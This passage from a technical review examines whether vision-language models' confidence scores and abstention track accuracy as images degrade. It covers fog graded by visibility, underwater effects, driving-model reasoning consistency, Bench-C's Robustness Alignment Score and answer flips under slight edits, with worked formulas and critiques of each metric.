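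Other evidence that 4-bit storage does harm is also weak. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models*, from March 2026, reports that 4-bit storage made Qwen2.5-VL-7B more sensitive to blur. The 4-bit version fell from 100 right answers to 97, while the 16-bit version stayed at 97. But the study used only questions that the 4-bit version got right on clean images, and the two versions were equally accurate after the blur. *Less Precise Can Be More Reliable* reports that lower precision often improved both accuracy and the quality of confidence scores, in more than 700,000 evaluations. Its models match images with text and don't write answers, so the result may not apply to VLMs like Qwen.

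### Internal confidence near 0.999

Internal confidence doesn't always vary as usefully as it did for Ferdous's 7B model. The March study tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a later model from the same family, at the same size and 4-bit precision. Its internal confidence averaged 0.999 on questions that it got right only 55.6% of the time.

The two results don't necessarily conflict. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* concludes that the score carries no information about which answers are right, but it gives no AUROC, and a nearly constant score can still be informative. If every right answer had scored 0.9999 and every wrong one 0.998, the mean would still be 0.999 and AUROC would be 1. A threshold between those values would separate right answers from wrong ones, although a user would need answers already marked right or wrong to find it.

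The paper suggests that short answers may push the score toward 1, since instruction training can make one token overwhelmingly likely. Long answers can have the same effect for another reason. The score is the geometric mean of the token probabilities:

$$c = \Bigl(\prod_{t=1}^{T} p_t\Bigr)^{1/T}$$

Suppose a reply says in 15 tokens that there are two wheels on a motorcycle. If the model gives "two" a probability of 0.5 and every other token a probability of 1, the score is 0.5^(1/15), or about 0.95. Averaging almost hides the low probability of "two", the only word that determines whether the answer is right. But a mean of 0.999 is too high for averaging alone to explain, so many of the deciding words must have had probabilities near 1. The software could also have raised the scores, because some programs sharpen the probabilities before choosing a token, and any score computed after that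 step will be close to 1.

The 55.6% accuracy is also approximate, because a reply counted as right if it contained the reference answer or was contained in it. "The boats look seaworthy" would count as wrong if the reference answer was "yes". Such errors would make the model look more overconfident than it was, but they would have to be very common to explain a gap of 44 points.

The study's smaller model, SmolVLM2-500M, gave more varied scores, but they were a poor guide to accuracy. Between 42% and 46% of its answers were right in every bin from 0.4 to 0.8, and accuracy rose clearly only above 0.9, to 72%. When it wrote captions, most of its scores were between 0.4 and 0.6, although 92% of the captions counted as right. A caption can be worded in many ways, which lowers the probability of each token even when the model has recognized the scene. The scoring was loose here too, because a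 caption needed only one matching content word to count as right.

### Stated confidence and written reasoning

In *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) found that stated confidence mostly doesn't reflect the reasoning that a model writes before answering. If it did, the score could still be useful. In September 2026 they tested Qwen3-VL models with four and eight billion parameters. Each model described the image, reasoned toward an answer and rated its confidence from 0 to 10. The images were undamaged, and most of the questions were mathematical.

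The most direct test gave the models a correct description, line of reasoning and answer, then introduced a single error, such as a wrong count, into one of the three. On a scale from 0 to 1, the error lowered confidence by an average of 0.06 for the 4B model and 0.08 for the 8B model. Errors in the description had the least effect.

Yang and colleagues also looked for words of doubt in the models' own reasoning, such as "wait" or "let me recheck". They measured confidence just before each one and again after the sentence that followed. For the 4B model, confidence changed by no more than 0.02 in 78.5% of cases and did not tend to fall.

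A third test hid the written reasoning from the computation that produces the rating. They summarize the result as

$$\text{TGS-self} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\mu(C \mid \text{reasoning visible}) - \mu(C \mid \text{reasoning hidden})\bigr]$$

where μ(*C*) is the average rating implied by the model's probabilities for 0 to 10, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The difference was 0.04 for the 4B model and 0.08 for the 8B model. A value near zero can be deceptive, however. If seeing the reasoning raised confidence by 0.2 for right answers and lowered it by 0.2 for wrong ones, and half the answers were right, the average would be zero even though the reasoning had been very informative.

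In another test, they replaced descriptions and reasoning with alternatives that used different wording or a different approach but were meant to keep the same answer. Confidence often stayed the same, but this is weaker evidence because an equally sound argument can justify the same confidence.

As in Ferdous's study, a larger model alone brought little improvement. The AUROC of stated confidence averaged 0.54 for the 4B model and 0.56 for the 8B model. Training the models to give better-calibrated confidence helped much more, raising AUROC to 0.76 and 0.77 and lowering ECE from above 0.40 to about 0.1. This is evidence against Ferdous's advice to avoid stated confidence regardless of model size, at least for models trained this way.

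The trained models' ratings did not depend more on the written reasoning. Hiding the reasoning left confidence almost unchanged or slightly higher. Yang and colleagues think that such models may learn how often they are right on questions of a given difficulty. A rating like that would resemble Score A, the score equal to accuracy at each brightness level. It could follow accuracy on dark images only if training had included such images, or if the model had some other way to learn how much they reduced accuracy.

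## Fog measured by visibility

Drivers describe fog by how far they can see. ImageNet-C grades fog from 1 to 5, and these severities don't correspond to any distance, so nobody can tell from a model's accuracy at severity 3 how it would do when visibility is 50 m. In October 2026, Fauzan and Surya graded fog by visibility in meters instead. They showed five small VLMs photographs with visibility from 250 m down to about 2 m, and recorded the visibility at which accuracy failed and whether confidence scores or an option to decline gave warning of the failure.

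### How the fog is drawn

Fog changes a photograph in two ways. It blocks some of the light from each object, and it scatters daylight toward the camera, which adds a pale haze. The standard model covers both. Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2017), in *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data*, used it to add fog to street scenes:

$$I = R\,t + L\,(1-t) \qquad\qquad t = e^{-\beta \ell}$$

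Here *R* is the brightness of a pixel in the clear photograph, *I* is its brightness in fog, and *L* is the brightness of the haze. The transmission *t* is the share of the object's light that reaches the camera. It falls exponentially with the distance *ℓ* to the object, and a larger β means thicker fog.

Ordinary photographs don't record distances, so Fauzan and Surya used a depth model, Depth Anything V2, to estimate the distance at every pixel. From that they computed *t* and mixed the clear pixel with haze. Visibility *V* is the distance at which transmission has dropped to 2%:

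$$e^{-\beta V} = 0.02 \quad\Rightarrow\quad V = \frac{3.912}{\beta}, \qquad t = 0.02^{\,\ell/V}$$

Suppose a car is 10 m away in haze of brightness 0.8, and its tire has brightness 0.1 and its door 0.5. At a visibility of 62.5 m, *t* is 0.02^(10/62.5), or 0.53. The tire's brightness becomes 0.43 and the door's 0.64, so about half the contrast is left. At a visibility of 7.8 m, *t* is 0.007, and both become about 0.80. The difference between them is smaller than one brightness step in an ordinary image file.

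Each halving of visibility squares the fraction of light that gets through the fog, so a picture can go from readable to blank over a few levels. The share of light lost depends only on the ratio of distance to visibility, so a car 40 m away would lose the same share as a car 10 m away at a quarter of the visibility.

The 2% threshold is a convention. Sakaridis and colleagues use 5%, which gives *V* = 2.996/β, a visibility about a quarter shorter for the same fog.

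### Five models from 250 m to 2 m

The 1,000 photographs came from COCO. In each one, a red box marked an object, and the model had to pick its category from four options. In a second task, the model had to say whether the boxed object belonged to a named category, once with the right category and once with a wrong one. The fog had eight levels, with visibility halving from each level to the next, from 250 m down to 1.95 m. To save time, the researchers gave Gemma-4-E2B only 600 of the photographs and Qwen3-VL-4B only 400.

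They recorded internal and stated confidence. They also added an option to decline, worded either as "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide" or as "I don't know". The table shows Qwen3-VL-2B's results on the four-option questions. The second column comes from the formula above.

| Visibility | Light arriving from 10 m | Accuracy | Internal confidence | Stated confidence | Declined, "too unclear" | Declined, "I don't know" |
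|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fog | 100% | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1% | 0% |
| 62.5 m | 53% | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 8% | 1% |
| 31.3 m | 29% | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 18% | 3% |
| 15.6 m | 8% | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 44% | 19% |
| 7.8 m | 0.7% | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 85% | 53% |
| 3.9 m | under 0.01% | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 94% | 66% |
| 1.95 m | under 0.01% | 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 93% | 64% |

The model got 26% right on a blank gray image, so the photograph no longer helped it at 3.9 m visibility. The other four models also kept most of their accuracy down to about 60 m and fell to their blank-image accuracy by about 4 m.

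### The gap between failure and warning

Fauzan and Surya measured how far a warning lags behind the failure. *V*_acc is the visibility at which accuracy is halfway between its clean value and chance. For Qwen3-VL-2B, that is halfway between 0.99 and 0.25, or 0.62, which it crosses at 12.4 m. *V*_aware is the visibility at which a warning signal has gone halfway. For a confidence score this means halfway from its clean value to chance, and for declining it means halfway from the clean rate to 100%. The gap is

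$$W = \log_{10}\frac{V_{\text{acc}}}{V_{\text{aware}}}$$

A *W* of 0 means both cross at the same visibility. At 0.3, visibility has halved again before the warning comes, and below 0 the warning comes first. If the depth model estimates every distance at half its true value, both visibilities are wrong by the same factor and *W* doesn't change.

| Four-option questions in fog | *V*_acc | *W*, internal | *W*, stated | *W*, "too unclear" | *W*, "I don't know" |
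|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 12.4 m | ≥ 0.80 | ≥ 0.80 | −0.06 | 0.18 |
| InternVL3.5-2B | 14.1 m | ≥ 0.86 | ≥ 0.86 | −0.11 | 0.05 |
| SmolVLM2-2.2B | 15.9 m | 0.07 | – | not meaningful | −0.10 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 13.3 m | ≥ 0.83 | ≥ 0.83 | −0.06 | −0.03 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 12.1 m | ≥ 0.79 | ≥ 0.79 | −0.21 | −0.06 |

The ≥ marks scores that had not fallen halfway by 1.95 m, where the test stopped. Fauzan and Surya describe these scores as falling at least a factor of 6.2 in visibility later than accuracy, but "later" is misleading for internal confidence, which probably would not have fallen halfway in any fog. Even on the blank image, the four models' internal confidence was 0.69 to 0.84, above the halfway mark. Adding one more level to the test would only have raised each bound by 0.3.

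The four internal scores reached the midpoint between their clean and final values at roughly 13 to 17 m of visibility, close to where accuracy did. But they fell by only 16 to 30 points, while accuracy fell by 67 to 74.

Within a fog level, internal confidence could still rank right answers above wrong ones. Qwen3-VL-2B's AUROC was 0.98 at 62.5 m and 0.89 at 15.6 m, but dropped to 0.53 at 1.95 m, where the model was guessing. A threshold that works in clear weather would let through many errors at low visibility. At 15.6 m and below, counting fog and water together, only 45% of the model's answers with confidence of 0.9 or more were right.

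A model can have a *W* near zero without being well calibrated, as SmolVLM2 did. Its internal confidence fell along with its accuracy, but was too low at 62.5 m visibility (0.70, when accuracy was 0.86) and too high at 1.95 m (0.38, when accuracy was 0.25).

A halfway mark can also hide a real response. In fog, Qwen3-VL-4B's stated confidence fell from 0.95 to 0.61, far more than any other model's on these questions. That was just short of the halfway mark of 0.60, so *W* does not distinguish it from Gemma's confidence, which stayed at 0.99 or above. Under water, Qwen3-VL-4B's confidence fell to 0.59, which gave a *W* of 0.75, with an interval of 0.38 to 1.05.

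Changing the request for stated confidence didn't help. On 300 of the photographs, the researchers told two models to give a low number if the image was too unclear to be sure. At 1.95 m visibility, Qwen3-VL-2B then stated 0.96 on average and InternVL3.5-2B stated 0.90.

The type of question mattered more. As the fog thickened, InternVL3.5-2B's stated confidence fell from 0.94 to 0.40 on the yes-or-no questions, in step with accuracy, but rose slightly on the four-option questions. Most other scores did worse on yes-or-no questions than on four-option ones. As the object disappeared, the models answered "No" to nearly everything, usually with high confidence, and "No" is right half the time.

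### Steps in the wrong direction

Fauzan and Surya also checked for reversals, where accuracy or confidence rose, or the model abstained less often, from one level to the next murkier one. The counts below come from their published values for fog and water, which they round to two decimals, so smaller reversals don't appear. Eight levels give seven steps per model and medium.

| | Four-option questions | Yes-or-no questions |
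|---|---|---|
| Accuracy rose | 2 of 70 | 0 of 70 |
| Internal confidence rose | 3 of 70 | 20 of 70 |
| Stated confidence rose | 7 of 56 | 14 of 56 |
| Declining fell, "too unclear" | 3 of 70 | – |
| Declining fell, "I don't know" | 4 of 70 | – |

Most of the reversals on the four-option questions were 0.01 or 0.02 and occurred at fog levels where accuracy was already near chance. However, a low number of reversals is weak evidence for a confidence score. Gemma's stated confidence moved the wrong way on only 2 of 14 steps, but it always stayed between 0.98 and 1.00.

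### Declining to answer

With the "too unclear" wording, four models declined 85% to 97% of the four-option questions at 7.8 m visibility. At 15.6 m, Qwen3-VL-4B declined 64% of the questions, but it got only 26% wrong without the option to decline. So it declined at least 38% of all the questions when it would have answered them correctly.

The option "I don't know" worked about as well for Gemma but much less well for Qwen3-VL-2B, which declined only 53% of the questions at 7.8 m. SmolVLM2 chose "too unclear" for 96% of the clean photographs, so its rate could hardly rise. On the yes-or-no questions, the other four models hardly ever declined, even when the picture was blank. Tests of an option to decline therefore need to use the same wording and kind of question as the system will, and to include clean images.

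Medical models show the same extremes. In *Beyond the Evidence Boundary*, Hao and Floresca (2026) gave three models the option to decline. On clean images, Ovis declined every question about a set of eye photographs, while LLaVA-Med declined no questions in any of the three image sets. Only MedGemma gave enough confident, correct answers to track how they changed as the images got worse.

Hao and Floresca added noise or blur to images in steps, ending with a black image. They looked for the first level at which MedGemma's share of confident right answers was no higher than always choosing the most common answer would give. At that level, it still answered between 16% and 100% of the questions, depending on the image set and the type of damage. Some of those answers were right, so these percentages are not error rates.

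### Underwater and on ImageNet-C's scale

The underwater images use the absorption of pure water, which removes red light about 28 times as fast as blue. Fauzan and Surya define visibility in these images by the color that travels farthest. At a visibility of 62.5 m, an object 10 m away keeps 53% of its blue light but about 5% of its green and almost none of its red. This probably explains why accuracy failed at longer visibilities under water, between 20.5 and 38.6 m.

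To place ImageNet-C's fog on the scale in meters, the researchers found the physical fog that leaves each photograph with the same contrast.

| ImageNet-C fog severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast left | 40% | 33% | 28% | 28% | 24% |
| Median visibility | 110 m | 82 m | 67 m | 65 m | 55 m |

Even at severity 5, no model lost more than two points of accuracy on the four-option questions. A graded test with this fog would show high confidence and high accuracy at every level, so overconfident models would pass.

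The conversion is rough. At each severity, photographs near the top of the range had six to eight times the visibility of those near the bottom. ImageNet-C's fog does not vary with distance, so the same haze matches thick fog in a close-up and thin fog in a wide view. The researchers had also planned to use a different measure of contrast but dropped it because it gave severity 5 a longer visibility than severity 1.

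Fog made for driving research is also much thinner than the fog in which these models failed. *SynFog* (2024) has visibility levels of 600, 300 and 150 m, and the thickest fog in *FogDrive* (2026) has a visibility of about 50 m. Those levels can still be hard, because cars on a road are often much farther away than the objects in COCO photographs. The median depth of the COCO scenes was 13.8 m by the depth model's estimate, close to the visibility at which the models failed. The failure point of 12 to 16 m therefore applies to scenes with a depth of about 14 m.

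### A driving model's stated reasons

Alpamayo-R1, a driving model with ten billion parameters, writes a sentence of reasoning (for example, that it is keeping its distance because a vehicle is directly ahead) and plans a path as a series of points. In May 2026, researchers tested whether a change in the sentence gives warning of a change in the path. They ran the model on 1,996 scenarios, with clean images and with eight effects applied: noise at four strengths, darkening, brightening, light fog and heavy fog. The fog strengths, 0.3 and 0.7, are software settings with no stated visibility distance.

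A planned path isn't simply right or wrong, so its error has to be a distance. The usual measure is average displacement error (ADE):

$$\text{ADE} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\lVert w_h - w_h^{*}\rVert$$

Here *w_h* is the *h*-th of *H* planned points and *w\*_h* is where the car actually was at that moment in the recording. ADE was about 2.0 m on clean images and at most 2.3 m under any effect.

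The warning test used another measure, the deviation *D* between the path planned from the clean images and the path planned from the altered ones. *D* averaged 21.8 m when the sentence changed and 4.1 m when it stayed the same. These can't be average distances between two paths. If both paths are about 2 m from the recorded one on average, they can't be more than about 4 m apart on average, but *D* averaged about 10 m over all runs. The formula suggests that *D* combines the distances at all the points:

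$$D = \sqrt{\sum_{h=1}^{H}\lVert w_h^{\text{clean}} - w_h^{\text{altered}}\rVert^2}$$

Moving each point on a 64-point path by 63 cm would make *D* equal 5 m, the study's limit for an unsafe change. Many of the "unsafe" paths may therefore have differed only slightly from the clean ones.

In the table, a changed sentence counts as an alarm. The first and last columns of figures are derived from the study's published rates. AUROC here is the chance that the wording changed more in a run with a large deviation than in a run without one.

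| Effect | Runs with *D* over 5 m | Share of these with an alarm | False alarms in other runs | AUROC | Runs over 5 m when the sentence stayed the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest noise | 19% | 79% | 4% | 0.87 | 5% |
| Light fog | 18% | 77% | 4% | 0.86 | 5% |
| Brightening | 35% | 73% | 10% | 0.81 | 14% |
| Heavy fog | 47% | 60% | 10% | 0.75 | 29% |
| Darkening | 52% | 64% | 13% | 0.75 | 31% |
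| Strongest noise | 71% | 63% | 27% | 0.68 | 55% |

The study reports a correlation of 0.99 between changes in reasoning and deviation, calculated from averages for the eight effects. Effects that change more sentences on average also change paths more. For individual runs the correlation was 0.53, which is the relevant figure for judging a single plan.

The last column shows why consistent reasoning is a warning signal and not a calibrated confidence score. When the sentence stayed the same, the risk of a large deviation was 5% in light fog, 29% in heavy fog and 55% under the strongest noise. Converting the signal into a probability would require knowing which effect was present and its strength. The signal is also least reliable in the worst conditions, when a driver would need it most.

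*D* also doesn't measure whether a path is wrong. Darkening changed 39% of the sentences, but ADE rose by only 0.05 m, so many of the altered plans were about as good as the clean ones. The alarm needs a clean copy of the same scene, which a car in fog doesn't have. The researchers suggest comparing sentences from one moment to the next, but haven't tested this.

The damaged image affects both the sentence and the path, so the two can change together without the sentence causing the path to change. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, checked whether Alpamayo-R1's path went to the side stated in its sentence. It did in 59 of 121 scenes, about the rate expected by chance. When they rewrote the sentence to state a different maneuver, the path moved about 15% as far as it did when they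 blanked the cameras.

Checking the sentence against the path doesn't require a clean copy. Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026), in *Drive the Thoughts*, did this by hand for 150 plans from the newer Alpamayo 1.5. They rejected 50 of the sentences as unreliable, mostly because the scene didn't support them. In 26 of the remaining 100 plans, the path didn't match the sentence, and 7 of those 26 paths were unsafe, compared with 2 of the other 74. On these 100 plans, even a perfect automatic version of the check would raise 19 false alarms to catch 7 of the 9 unsafe paths, and it would first need a way to screen out unreliable sentences.

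## Bench-C: changes that accuracy hides

If fog turns eight right answers wrong and eight wrong answers right, accuracy stays the same. Sui and colleagues looked for changes like these with Bench-C, a set of multiple-choice questions first published in November 2025 and since revised. They compared the probabilities a model gives the answer options with and without an effect such as fog, which can reveal a change even when the model picks the same option both times.

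### How the questions were chosen

The questions come from six existing collections that include charts, maps, puzzles and street scenes. Sui and colleagues drew about 4,000 questions from them, balanced by kind of task, and applied 19 ImageNet-C effects at five severities. They then ran three small models and measured how much each model's answer varied over the five severities of an effect. If π_k is the share of the five answers that chose option *k* out of *K*, the variation is

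$$\text{variation} = \frac{1 - \sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_k^2}{1 - 1/K}$$

Five identical answers score 0. On a four-option question, three answers of A and two of B score (1 − 0.36 − 0.16)/0.75 = 0.64. The researchers averaged this score over effects and models, dropped every question with an average of zero, and favored questions whose answers varied a lot and that differed from those already chosen. They kept 849 questions, with 80,655 altered versions in total.

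The selection removes questions on which every model looks robust, but it also limits how the averages can be used. The 13 models tested lost between 4.0 and 11.5 points of accuracy on questions chosen because answers to them change easily. Qwen2.5-VL lost the most, but its loss over the whole pool would have been only about 2.4 points if the effects had changed nothing on the other four-fifths. The averages also give more weight to the questions that varied most. They can be used to compare models on sensitive questions, but not to estimate how much an effect lowers accuracy on ordinary ones.

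None of the three small models is among the 13 tested, so the selection doesn't depend on the tested models' own mistakes. It may still favor questions on which a small model was guessing, since guesses vary too. It can also miss damage, because the formula compares only the altered versions with one another. If a model answers A on the clean image and B at all five severities, the formula gives 0.

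### Reading the option probabilities

For a model that anyone can download, the researchers turn its raw scores for the answer options into probabilities, as a classifier does with its labels. They use the highest probability as the model's internal confidence in its answer. This measure leaves out any probability the model gave to replies outside those options, such as a refusal.

For closed models, Bench-C estimates the probabilities from repeated answers, as in MedQ-Deg. It tests this method on Qwen3-VL-Plus with 100 questions and one effect. The summary score, explained below, was −0.037 using the probabilities directly and −0.036 using repeated answers. These averages are close, but the two methods could still disagree on individual answers.

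### The Robustness Alignment Score

The Robustness Alignment Score (RAS) combines two changes. The first is the change in uncertainty, measured as entropy and scaled to run from 0 to 1:

$$S = \frac{-\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log p_k}{\log K} \qquad\qquad \Delta S = S_{\text{altered}} - S_{\text{clean}}$$

The second is the change in calibration error. For a single answer, this error is the distance between the confidence and the outcome, where *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

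$$C = \bigl|\,y - \max_k p_k\,\bigr| \qquad\qquad \Delta C = C_{\text{altered}} - C_{\text{clean}}$$

The November 2025 version combines them as

$$\text{RAS} = -\Delta C \;-\; [\Delta C]_+\,[-\Delta S]_+ \;-\; [\Delta S]_+\,[-\Delta C]_+$$

where [*x*]₊ is *x* if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The first term rewards a smaller calibration error. The second is an extra penalty when the model becomes more certain while its calibration error grows. The third is a penalty for hesitation, when the model becomes less certain although its calibration error shrinks.

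The table applies the formula to a four-option question. The top option has a probability of 0.9 or 0.6, and the other three share the rest equally, so *S* is 0.31 or 0.80, respectively.

| Change after the effect | ΔS | ΔC | RAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer falls from 0.9 to 0.6 | +0.49 | +0.30 | −0.30 |
| Wrong answer rises from 0.6 to 0.9 | −0.49 | +0.30 | −0.45 |
| Wrong answer falls from 0.9 to 0.6 | +0.49 | −0.30 | +0.15 |
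| Wrong answer at 0.9 becomes a right one at 0.6 | +0.49 | −0.50 | +0.26 |

It makes sense to penalize growing confidence in a wrong answer more than lost confidence in a right one. The hesitation penalty is harder to defend. In the last row, it marks down a right answer for having little support. A good confidence score should become less sure of a wrong answer, but in the third row the penalty halves the reward for doing so.

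A larger problem is that RAS, when averaged over many questions, can favor an overconfident model over one whose confidence matches its accuracy. Suppose two models each get 90 of 100 clean images right, with a confidence of 0.9 in every answer. An effect then turns 30 of each model's right answers wrong. The first model lowers its confidence to 0.6 throughout, matching its new accuracy, while the second stays at 0.9. The first passes the graded test and the second fails, but the first gets the worse RAS, −0.31 compared with −0.24.

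The ranking comes from the plain distance between confidence and outcome, not from the penalties, since the first term alone gives −0.30 for the first model and −0.24 for the second. When 60% of answers are right, staying at 0.9 confidence gives a smaller average distance than dropping to 0.6, even though 0.6 matches the accuracy. The Brier score reverses the ranking because it squares the distances, so the error grows by 0.15 for the first model and by 0.24 for the second.

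RAS is a reasonable measure of how much an effect disturbs a model's predictions, since an undisturbed model scores zero. It doesn't measure whether confidence fell by the right amount.

### Support, overconfidence and recovery

The table shows four of the 13 models. The changes in entropy and calibration error come from the first version of the study, and the RAS values come from the revised one. The revised version has the same accuracy losses for all the models, but its RAS values are 0.002 to 0.011 higher, so the calculation must have changed.

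| | Clean accuracy | Accuracy loss, points | ΔS | ΔC | RAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mPLUG-Owl3 | 0.465 | 4.9 | +0.035 | +0.036 | −0.049 |
| Falcon2-VLM | 0.441 | 4.0 | +0.027 | +0.045 | −0.058 |
| Gemma3 | 0.428 | 6.1 | +0.011 | +0.056 | −0.073 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.667 | 11.5 | +0.071 | +0.109 | −0.118 |

Qwen2.5-VL had the highest accuracy on the altered images (0.552) but the lowest RAS. Sui and colleagues interpret this as silent damage, in which an answer stays the same but loses support. The averages are weak evidence for that, because average RAS mostly measures lost accuracy, and Qwen2.5-VL also lost the most accuracy. Across the 13 models, the rankings by RAS and by accuracy loss have a rank correlation of 0.96, and ΔC is within 0.015 of the accuracy loss for every model.

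Individual answers are better evidence of hidden changes. When mPLUG-Owl3 was given images with the heaviest snow, RAS still varied from −0.128 to +0.071 among predictions that did not flip. Losing support for a right answer isn't necessarily a fault, because if snow makes errors more likely, confidence should fall even on answers that turn out to be right.

Growing confidence in a wrong answer is harder to justify. In one example, DeepSeek-VL2-Small answered a question wrongly on the clean image, and defocus blur made it more confident in a wrong answer. Changing the brightness or adding spatter led it to the right answer.

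Gemma3's average uncertainty barely rose under the effects. With four options, its clean entropy of 0.079 corresponds to a confidence of about 0.98, though it got only 43% of the clean images right. If all its answers were equally uncertain, the 0.011 rise in entropy would lower confidence by about 0.3 percentage points, while accuracy fell by 6.1 points.

The revised version also tracks each answer as severity rises. Some answers that are right on the clean image become wrong and later recover, which the researchers call transient loss. In persistent loss, the answer becomes wrong and stays wrong. For answers that start out wrong, transient correction means becoming right and then wrong again, and persistent correction means becoming right and staying right.

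For transient loss, uncertainty and calibration error rose on average in all 13 models. The rise in calibration error is nearly automatic, because when a right answer turns wrong, *C* grows whenever the model's confidences in the two answers average more than 0.5. The rise in uncertainty is more informative, because the models could have stayed equally sure. For persistent loss, most models again became less certain, but Gemma3 became more certain. An average over all answers would hide that difference. When a correction was only temporary, uncertainty often did not drop, but several models became more certain when the correction lasted.

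### How mild damage can raise accuracy

Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, and on 20 of the 100 it gives the right option and a wrong one nearly equal probability. On the clean images it gets 10 of those 20 right. A slight blur shifts the probabilities, which turns 4 of the right answers wrong and 6 of the wrong answers right. Accuracy rises to 62%, although the blur hasn't made the images any easier to recognize. A different slight blur might have turned 6 right answers wrong and 4 wrong answers right, lowering accuracy to 58%. Heavier blur also affects the other 80 questions, where the model has 50 right answers to lose.

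In *Looks the Same, Answers Differently*, Jung, Jeong and colleagues (2026) found evidence of such near-ties. They compared the text that two models wrote about original and slightly altered images when the final answers differed. The two most likely tokens were less than 0.3 apart in probability at 93.0% of the positions where the predictions diverged, but at only 11.7% of the other positions.

In Bench-C, the mildest severity raised accuracy in 28 of the 247 combinations of model and effect. The table gives four of them, with counts out of 849 questions.

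| | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Net gain, points | Answers that crossed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon2-VLM, brightness | 40 | 29 | 1.3 | 8.1% |
| Falcon2-VLM, elastic distortion | 69 | 66 | 0.4 | 15.9% |
| SAIL-VL, fog | 41 | 40 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| mPLUG-Owl3, spatter | 12 | 9 | 0.4 | 2.5% |

The first row shows the largest gain of the 28. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 40 to 29 would occur more than one time in five, so these gains are not evidence that mild damage helps.

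Sui and colleagues also call the gains illusory, partly because RAS was negative in all 28 cases. This is a weaker argument because the penalties in the formula can only subtract. When answers change in opposite directions, the gains and losses in the first term cancel, but the penalties add up. Five of the 28 cases had a negative RAS even though average uncertainty and average calibration error had both fallen.

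### The visual quality paradox

In June 2025, Xing, Guo and colleagues argued in *Demystifying the Visual Quality Paradox in Multimodal Large Language Models* that some of these gains are real. They applied noise, two kinds of blur, snow and fog, and found that models sometimes did better on images that people would consider worse, which they called a paradox.

LLaVA-v1.5-7B scored 23.3% on MathVista, a set of mathematical questions about images, and between 24.1% and 24.8% when each of the five effects was applied to the images. Fog raised LLaVA-v1.6's score from 26.5% to 30.7%. The gains were mostly in questions that require reasoning. On questions about text in images, every effect lowered both models' accuracy, and defocus blur lowered LLaVA-v1.6's by more than 12 points.

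They propose that damaging an image focuses the model on the parts that matter. They measured LLaVA-v1.5's attention, meaning how strongly each part of the image influences the answer, and divided it by the model's attention when asked only for a general description. On ScienceQA, a set of science questions, this relative attention generally became more concentrated as images got worse.

Concentrated attention doesn't necessarily improve answers. Snow and fog lowered LLaVA-v1.5's accuracy on the ScienceQA questions with images by more than a point, while noise and blur raised it by less than one. The study doesn't report right-to-wrong and wrong-to-right changes separately, so near-ties could explain the small gains just as well. Near-ties are a less natural explanation for the 4.2-point rise, but that rise is the largest of many comparisons.

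The stronger Qwen2.5-VL-3B never gained from an effect. Its accuracy on MathVista fell from 61.6% to between 52.9% and 57.5% with every effect except fog, which left it unchanged. Some of the fog results need checking. Two other models, Phi-3-Vision and Phi-3.5-Vision, each have 20 published figures for fog, all identical to those for the original images. This would be very unlikely if the fog had been applied.

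### When accuracy and confidence both stay flat

An edit that seems harmless to a human viewer can still change many of a model's answers. In *Same Answer, Different Representations*, Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) rescaled 3,493 images for Qwen3-VL-2B. This turned 95 right answers wrong and 106 wrong answers right, so accuracy rose by only 0.3 points even though 5.8% of answers switched between right and wrong. In all, 7.9% of answers changed. The other 2% or so went from one wrong option to another, which doesn't affect accuracy.

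The share of affected images grows with the number of edits tried. In the same study, at least one of several edits changed an answer for 37.6% of images. Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025) found a similar share, about a third, in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*.

More accurate models can change their answers too. Jung and colleagues made slight exposure changes to images in physics questions and report flip rates of 9.6% for GPT-5.5 and 21.7% for Claude Opus 4.8, which both got over 90% right on the originals. Their method draws many random exposures per image, so these figures may count a question if any one exposure changed the answer. Commercial models can also answer differently when asked the same thing twice, so a tester should send the unaltered image twice to measure how many answers change without any alteration.

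These changes matter in a graded test because two very different confidence scores can have the same flat mean. For example, an effect might turn 8 of 100 answers from right to wrong and 8 from wrong to right, which leaves accuracy unchanged.

| | The 8 that became wrong | The 8 that became right | The other 84 | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score that follows the changes | 0.7 to 0.4 | 0.4 to 0.7 | no change | no change |
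| Score that moves the wrong way | 0.4 to 0.7 | 0.7 to 0.4 | no change | no change |

Accuracy and mean confidence are flat in both rows, so both scores pass a test that compares only those two measures. AUROC within each level would be higher for the first score, but the difference could be small because so few answers changed. It therefore helps to examine the changed answers separately, much as VLM-UQBench compares uncertainty image by image.

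When a model gives two different answers to the same question, at most one can be right. Accuracy over such pairs is at most 50%, so a confidence score that averages 0.9 over them is at least 40 points too high. Even a well-calibrated score may be somewhat too high on these pairs, because you can't tell from one image alone which answers will change. But if confidence is no lower on the answers that changed than on those that didn't, the score gave no sign of which answers were likely to change.

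## VLM-UQBench: comparing each image with its altered copy

*VLM-UQBench* compares a model's uncertainty about each image with its uncertainty about an altered copy. A tester can then check whether uncertainty rose on the answers that the alteration turned from right to wrong. The paper appeared in February 2026 and has since gone through a major revision.

The real photographs come from VizWiz, a collection of pictures that blind people took and sent in with a question. The researchers chose four sets of 150 items: clean items, poor images, invalid or subjective questions, and questions that the image doesn't settle. The last set contains 28 duplicates, so the 600 entries cover 572 different items.

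VLM-UQBench made its pairs by altering only clean items: the 150 clean VizWiz photographs, 150 images from another standard collection, and 600 questions about CLEVR scenes, which are computer-generated pictures of simple objects. Each scene comes with a list of every object's color, size, material and shape, from which software can work out the right answers.

| What changes | Alterations |
|---|---|
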